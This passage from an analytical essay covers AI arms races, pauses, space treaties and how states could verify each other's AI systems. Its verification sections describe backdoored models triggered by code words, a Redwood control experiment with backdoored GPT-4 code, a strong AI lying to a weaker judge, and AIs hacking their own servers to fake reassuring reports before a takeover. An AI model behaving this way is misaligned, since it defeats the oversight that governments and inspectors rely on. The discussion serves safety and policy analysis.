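Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear of a rival can outweigh a shared risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad. They will go ahead, even though they would prefer that neither country build one. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so the 20 percent risk in such an example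 is partly a result of racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, so players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. If that is right, convincing governments that a disaster would be terrible won't be enough to stop them from racing. They would also need some assurance about what their rivals were doing.

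### How large and lasting a lead would be

Shulman told Patel that a country with a lead of a year or two would have time to be careful and could wait before building dangerous robot armies, whereas close rivals might rush. But he thinks a lead of that size could also be enough to dominate everyone else, so it frightens the leader's rivals.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, reach a related conclusion using a model of competition over risky technology. When the rewards for leading are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In the deals they study, the leader shares some of its technology and the follower gives up another, more dangerous kind. The follower can still threaten to resume the race if the leader cheats.

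It is unclear whether a lead would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced two broad patterns. In one, the follower copies the technology or invests enough to catch up. In the other, even a modest lead grows until the follower can no longer compete.

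Self-improving AI can produce the second pattern, but Sytsma finds that it isn't necessary. A leader that uses AI more widely learns more from it and can spend its extra income on more hardware. A follower can slow leads of this kind more easily than those driven by self-improving AI, especially if it acts while the gap is small. That is sensible economic advice, but it gives a follower the same reason to act early as the commitment problem does. The model assumes that AGI can replace all human labour and that people keep control of it. It supports Shulman's claim that a lead could become permanent, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

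Katzke and Futerman doubt that gradual growth could give one country a decisive military lead, because its rivals would notice in time to spy on it or attack it, and the technology would probably spread across borders. They think only a very sudden jump in capability could produce such a lead. Their objection is strong if industry takes years to double, but weaker if it doubles every month, since a rival might then have less than a year to notice the gap, decide what to do and act.

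Theft could also shorten a lead. Soviet spies stole secrets even from the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman argue that good security wouldn't solve the leader's problem, because a rival that couldn't steal the technology would have more reason to attack the data centres and chip factories behind it. They think the rival could do this without starting a nuclear war, perhaps through a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, in the hope that the leader wouldn't escalate.

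### Would people demand a slower pace?

Wiblin suggested that growth might make people more cautious. After the economy had doubled a few times, they would be far richer and have much more to lose. They would also see the world changing every few months. People tend to spend more on safety as they get richer, and better technology might make it easier for countries to check that others were keeping an agreement. People might then choose to give up some income for a slower and safer transition.

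Shulman agreed that there would be good reasons to slow down. For example, new technology might make biological weapons very effective until defences caught up. But he said that people would use the same concern for safety to argue against a pause, since they would fear another country going faster. Voters might also resist a delay if they knew that more research would soon cure diseases that were killing people.

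Shulman doesn't think the history of nuclear power shows that governments would hold AI back. A country that rejects nuclear power stations pays somewhat more for electricity, but it doesn't become helpless against its neighbours. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and every major power either built them or relied on an ally that had. Also, if one country welcomed robot factories while others refused them, it could grow enormously, which would put pressure on the others to follow.

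Shulman thinks a real slowdown needs an agreement that limits the fear of a sudden military advantage. He was willing to debate whether the chance of a slowdown was 10 percent or 90 percent, but he would not assume that ordinary caution would be enough. By 2024 the United States was already restricting exports of advanced chips, and both it and China were subsidising their chip industries, although AI had not yet changed the balance of power between them.

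## How to make an agreement that holds

Shulman wants governments to commit early and save most of the slowdown for later. An advance deal depends on nobody yet knowing who will win, and the means of verifying it will take years to build. But he thinks extra time is most valuable near the end, when AI is automating its own improvement.

### When to deal and when to pause

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Shulman didn't sign it, although he supported a later letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that what happens during a pause matters most. Suppose the world has ten years to prepare for AGI, followed by two critical months. Adding six months to the ten years gives safety researchers 5 percent more time, while adding six months to the critical period gives them four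 times as long, with the dangerous systems available to study.

He also thought a voluntary pause would favour the companies least worried about extinction, because they would gain on the more worried companies that stopped. The heads of several leading AI companies had signed the extinction letter but not the pause letter. Countries that stayed out would gain too, especially as the pause letter covered training but not the building of chip factories and data centres. A closer race would make it harder for everyone to be cautious later.

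Shulman had also argued, in a written comment that Wiblin summarised in the interview, that people who worry about AI should ask for measures that improve safety a lot and annoy everyone else only a little, and that an early pause does the reverse. He would put an early pause far down his list, below government supervision of the race between companies and work on making AI safe. He liked the American executive order of October 2023, which made developers report the training of powerful new models, because it let the government see what was coming without giving up the option of a later pause. President Trump revoked it after less than fifteen months, so an executive order is a weak basis for verification that has to last for years.

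In arguing against the letter, Shulman assumes that an early pause would use up the willingness to pause. But that willingness might grow with practice, since governments that had halted training once would know how to do it again. His plan also needs clear evidence of danger to arrive in time. He told Patel that overwhelming evidence eventually persuades most people, as it did with climate change, but that took decades. An AI that was good at appearing friendly could hide the danger until it was able to act.

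Shulman's objections apply mainly to a pause that some parties ignore. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. He ranked an international deal to control the pace near the end as the best outcome. A race between large blocs came second, with the leader far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. A close race among companies was the worst. The second outcome lowers the risk of an accident, but it leaves the other blocs exposed to whatever the leader does with its lead.

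### What a supplier could ask for

A smaller country like the Netherlands might make demands in return for the chip-making machines that the Dutch company ASML builds. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that because American companies develop the leading AI models under American law, a Dutch politician should want a promised share of the benefits as well as the assurance about the oceans and space. He would add a promise not to use AI to manipulate other countries' elections.

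The Dutch would also need a way to check that the agreement is being kept. Shulman suggests that they develop enough AI expertise of their own to judge how a model will behave, and station staff in the American data centres that train the leading models. Tracking advanced chips could help, because it would show where anyone could train a rival model.

The timing matters because the Dutch could lose their bargaining power. An AI that can do all the work people can do could help design a replacement for ASML's machines. Once a replacement existed, the Dutch could no longer punish a broken promise by withholding the machines. They would do better to ask for things that the United States has to deliver in advance, such as access to data centres and a say in how developers train the models.

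### Who would own the asteroids

Under the Outer Space Treaty (*Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, 1967), the exploration and use of space are "the province of all mankind", and states must carry them out for the benefit of all countries. The treaty has no formula for dividing those benefits. Shulman described it as making space "the common heritage of all mankind", but that phrase comes from a later agreement.

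Its ban on national appropriation is more relevant to his scenario. No state can acquire the Moon or an asteroid by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". A leader that sent robots to every asteroid would own none of them. But it would own the robots and everything they built there, and a latecomer would have to consult it before doing anything that might harmfully interfere with them. So the leader could become the only state able to use the asteroids, even though it had claimed none. Other states could object that the treaty also guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies, but they would have no court or police force to enforce that guarantee.

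The treaty lets parties inspect each other's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. The inspection rule doesn't cover solar power stations or computers floating in open space, where Shulman expects much of the industry to go.

Any party can leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. If a leading country gave notice only when its robots began doubling in number every month, the treaty would bind it through the first 12 doublings. A government that saw the expansion coming could give notice a year earlier and be out of the treaty when the expansion began.

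The "common heritage" wording is in the 1979 *Moon Agreement*, which covers the whole solar system except the Earth. Its parties promise to set up rules for mining when it is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly. They must give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that contributed "either directly or indirectly" to exploring the Moon. This comes close to what Shulman wants for the Dutch, and the Netherlands has been a party since 1983. But the United Nations' status list for the agreement has only 17 parties. The United States, China and Russia are not among them, and Saudi Arabia left in January 2024.

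The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring space, had 70 signatories by July 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). They cover only governments' civil activities. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", but some international lawyers disagree, according to the blog post *Happy Birthday Artemis Accords*. Existing law thus leaves open how much one country may take. The assurance Shulman wants would need new terms that limit each state's use of space and provide a way to measure it.

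### Checking a rival's AI

Wiblin doubted that the Dutch could rely on their inspections. Once they had approved a model, couldn't the United States switch to another one?

Shulman first discussed a different problem, that a model may behave well in every test and then change sides in a crisis that testers can't convincingly stage. It might support a company's chief executive against the government, or one faction in a civil war. Someone could arrange this with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a special trigger, such as a code word, sets off. Finding out whether a model would join a human coup is much the same problem as finding out whether it would join an AI takeover, so progress on either should help with both.

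Shulman would prefer inspectors from several states to help write the code from the start and to examine the training data. They might be able to make sure that nobody put in a backdoor, even if they couldn't find one in the finished model. If that proves too hard, the states could agree on a short, clear training recipe, and each could train its own copy, which it could then trust. But several states would then have AIs that could help make weapons of mass destruction, and he expects this to be harder to manage than a single AI that follows rules set by all of them.

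These methods show what a model is like when the inspectors approve it. To rule out the leader switching models later, inspectors also need to know which model the computers are running and whether the leader has other computers elsewhere. Dutch staff in the data centres and chip tracking would help. Shulman also suggests that AIs as capable as people could report anyone who tried to steal or reprogram them. That would deter tampering with the approved model, but it wouldn't expose a new one that the leader had trained in secret.

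He concedes that backdoors may escape detection. Russia and China can't buy a copy of Windows and find every flaw in it, and intelligence agencies that search the same software tend to find different flaws. To take an invented example, suppose two agencies each find 50 flaws, and only 5 are on both lists. If they searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the software has about 500 flaws, and the agencies have missed about 400 of them. A deliberately hidden flaw would be harder to find than most.

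Wiblin suggested that both sides could inspect all the training data, retrain the model from scratch and check that the results matched. Shulman thought this too optimistic, because people have hidden deliberate vulnerabilities even in open-source software. A full record of how a model was made would still help, because a cheater would have more chances to make a mistake.

Another approach is to make backdoors harmless without finding them. Shulman mentions extra training that limits how a model can react to a trigger, and systems in which several models vote. If each of three models had an independent 10 percent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least two did would be 2.8 percent. The benefit would shrink if the same saboteur had access to all three or if their developers used the same poisoned data.

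A leader may also refuse to hand over its model at all, because its bargaining power comes from the model. For this case, Shulman proposes that the weaker side's AI cross-examine the stronger one. Checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so a weaker AI might catch a stronger one lying if both had to follow strict rules. The stronger AI might have to state its predictions before an experiment, do the work on camera and give consistent answers to repeated questions.

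Researchers could test such rules by rewarding a strong model for deceiving a weaker judge and seeing whether it succeeds. Shulman pointed to an early experiment of this kind by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had GPT-4 write programs containing backdoors and tested procedures for getting useful code from it without letting the backdoors through. He said Redwood made some progress but didn't catch everything. He hopes later versions will work even against a superintelligence that is trying to lie.

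Cross-examination works better for questions that an argument can settle than for those that depend on facts outside the conversation. A stronger AI could prove that a safety method works by giving an argument that the weaker side can follow, but it couldn't prove in the same way that its owner has no hidden data centre. Shulman expects cross-examination to close only part of the gap.

All of these checks run on computers. Shulman warned Patel that AIs that had hacked their own servers could feed every government reassuring reports while preparing to take over. An agreement between states therefore depends on computer security good enough to resist the AIs as well as foreign spies.

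Verification will be easier once AI technology is mature, because each side can then train its own AI and ask it for advice. It will be harder early on, when one side is ahead and the other can't judge what it sees, but that is also when a deal made in advance is most useful. Shulman therefore wants governments to fund verification research now. This is also in their own interest, since an army that runs on a contractor's AI could find that a code word makes the AI work for the contractor.

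### Staying level while both sides grow

Even perfect inspection only reveals cheating, so an agreement also needs a way to respond to it. Shulman told Patel that a slower transition would let the parties set up mutual transparency and play tit for tat, with each side holding back as long as it saw the other doing so. Forethought develops the same idea. The great powers would grow in step, and each would answer a small violation with a small retaliation. No power could gain a decisive lead in a single move, so the threat to stop cooperating would remain effective.

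This works only if each side notices cheating quickly. Suppose two blocs start level and one secretly doubles its industry twice in the time the agreement allows for one doubling. The table shows its lead at the point when the other side finds out.

| Agreed doubling time | Found after 1 month | Found after 3 months | Found after 1 year |
|--|--|--|--|
| 15 years, as today | 0.4% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 year | 6% | 19% | 2 times as large |
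| 1 month | 2 times as large | 8 times as large | 4,096 times as large |

At today's pace of growth, yearly inspections would be enough, but if industry doubled every month, even a three-month delay could be fatal. A slowdown therefore makes the rest of the deal easier to enforce. Shulman said he could accept an economy that doubled every year, and that pace would leave inspectors some time to work.

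The blocs could also agree to remain vulnerable to each other. Forethought points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. Shulman expects a leader to escape nuclear deterrence by building huge numbers of defensive weapons, so a modern agreement would need to limit those too. Forethought worries that a state might secretly build the decisive technology and that such a balance may be too fragile.

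Forethought's more ambitious proposals would have AIs enforce the deal. Each side could authorize an AI to retaliate, or even to damage that side's own assets if its leaders broke the deal. Or the blocs could jointly build an impartial military controlled by AIs that are bound to enforce the terms. States have never trusted a world police force, because whoever captured it would rule everyone. Forethought thinks jointly designed AIs might be harder to capture. But they could still contain backdoors, which would be more valuable in a world police force than anywhere else. Forethought also accepts that leaders may find such schemes too strange to trust.

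### Security forces that refuse illegal orders

Shulman thinks democracy survives partly because the losers of an election expect fair treatment and another chance to win, and partly because soldiers may refuse to take part in a coup. Once robots do the fighting, that second protection disappears unless someone designs them to refuse too.

Wiblin pointed out that making military AI obey human instructions is not enough, since one general could then command every weapon in the country. Shulman agreed that the AIs should refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must. They should also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, or a plotter could change their rules before giving the order.

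The AIs would then need to know which orders are illegal. In several Latin American crises, Shulman said, the president and the congress each claimed to be in the right, the supreme court was divided or took one side, and the army decided the matter. He would have the parties audit the AIs' principles together and approve them by a large supermajority. With a two-thirds threshold, a governing party with 52 percent of the seats would need votes from about another 15 percent of the legislature. He cites the American election commission, which includes members of both parties, as an existing body of this kind. But that commission often deadlocks, and a deadlock over the army's rules could be dangerous.

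Disputes would also have to go to court quickly. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold during a six-month case. Shulman suggested giving supreme courts immediate jurisdiction, and perhaps holding elections more often. Wiblin noted that more frequent elections would be very hard to arrange in the United States, because terms are fixed and changing them would take a constitutional amendment. Shulman admitted that such reforms require a lot of foresight and face great inertia.

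If AIs that resist reprogramming have bad goals or misjudge what the law requires, people might be unable to correct them. Shulman's proposal therefore depends on solving the alignment problem first, as he says. Leaving the AIs easy to change isn't safe either. He told Patel that a little extra training had been enough to reverse a chatbot's political leanings. If developers could change the real motives of an AI army as easily, the army would be under the control of whoever trained it.

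### The risk of locking in a bad settlement

Rules strong enough to stop a coup could also protect a dictator. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that robot police might obey only a president, or a parliament, or a wider electorate, and that whichever arrangement came first could become very hard to change.

Past regimes have sometimes changed because their own leaders lost faith in them. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible, and he wouldn't use violence to hold it together. Shulman fears that a future regime could use AI to choose and train officials for loyalty, which would keep anyone like Gorbachev from reaching power. The leaders might also come to believe their own propaganda. His best guess is still that AI will help people agree on the facts. When Wiblin asked how to prevent this kind of misuse, Shulman at first said he had no answer.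 He then suggested warning such leaders of the danger to themselves and denying oppressive governments access to the most powerful models, though those governments could still use openly released ones.

Forethought proposes renegotiating in stages as a remedy for a bad international settlement. A first agreement might cover only the resources that states could use within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But a bloc that has pulled ahead by the time of the review can demand far better terms, and both sides may race to get ahead.

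A safer agreement would make the guaranteed minimum shares and the ban on seizing power permanent, because a stronger party would later want to remove them. The other terms would stay open, so the parties could revise how they use their shares and how they divide anything above the minimum as they learn more. Even this agreement would fix some choices too early. The governments that sign it would decide who counts as a party, and the people and AIs who come later would have to live with minimum shares they had no part in setting.
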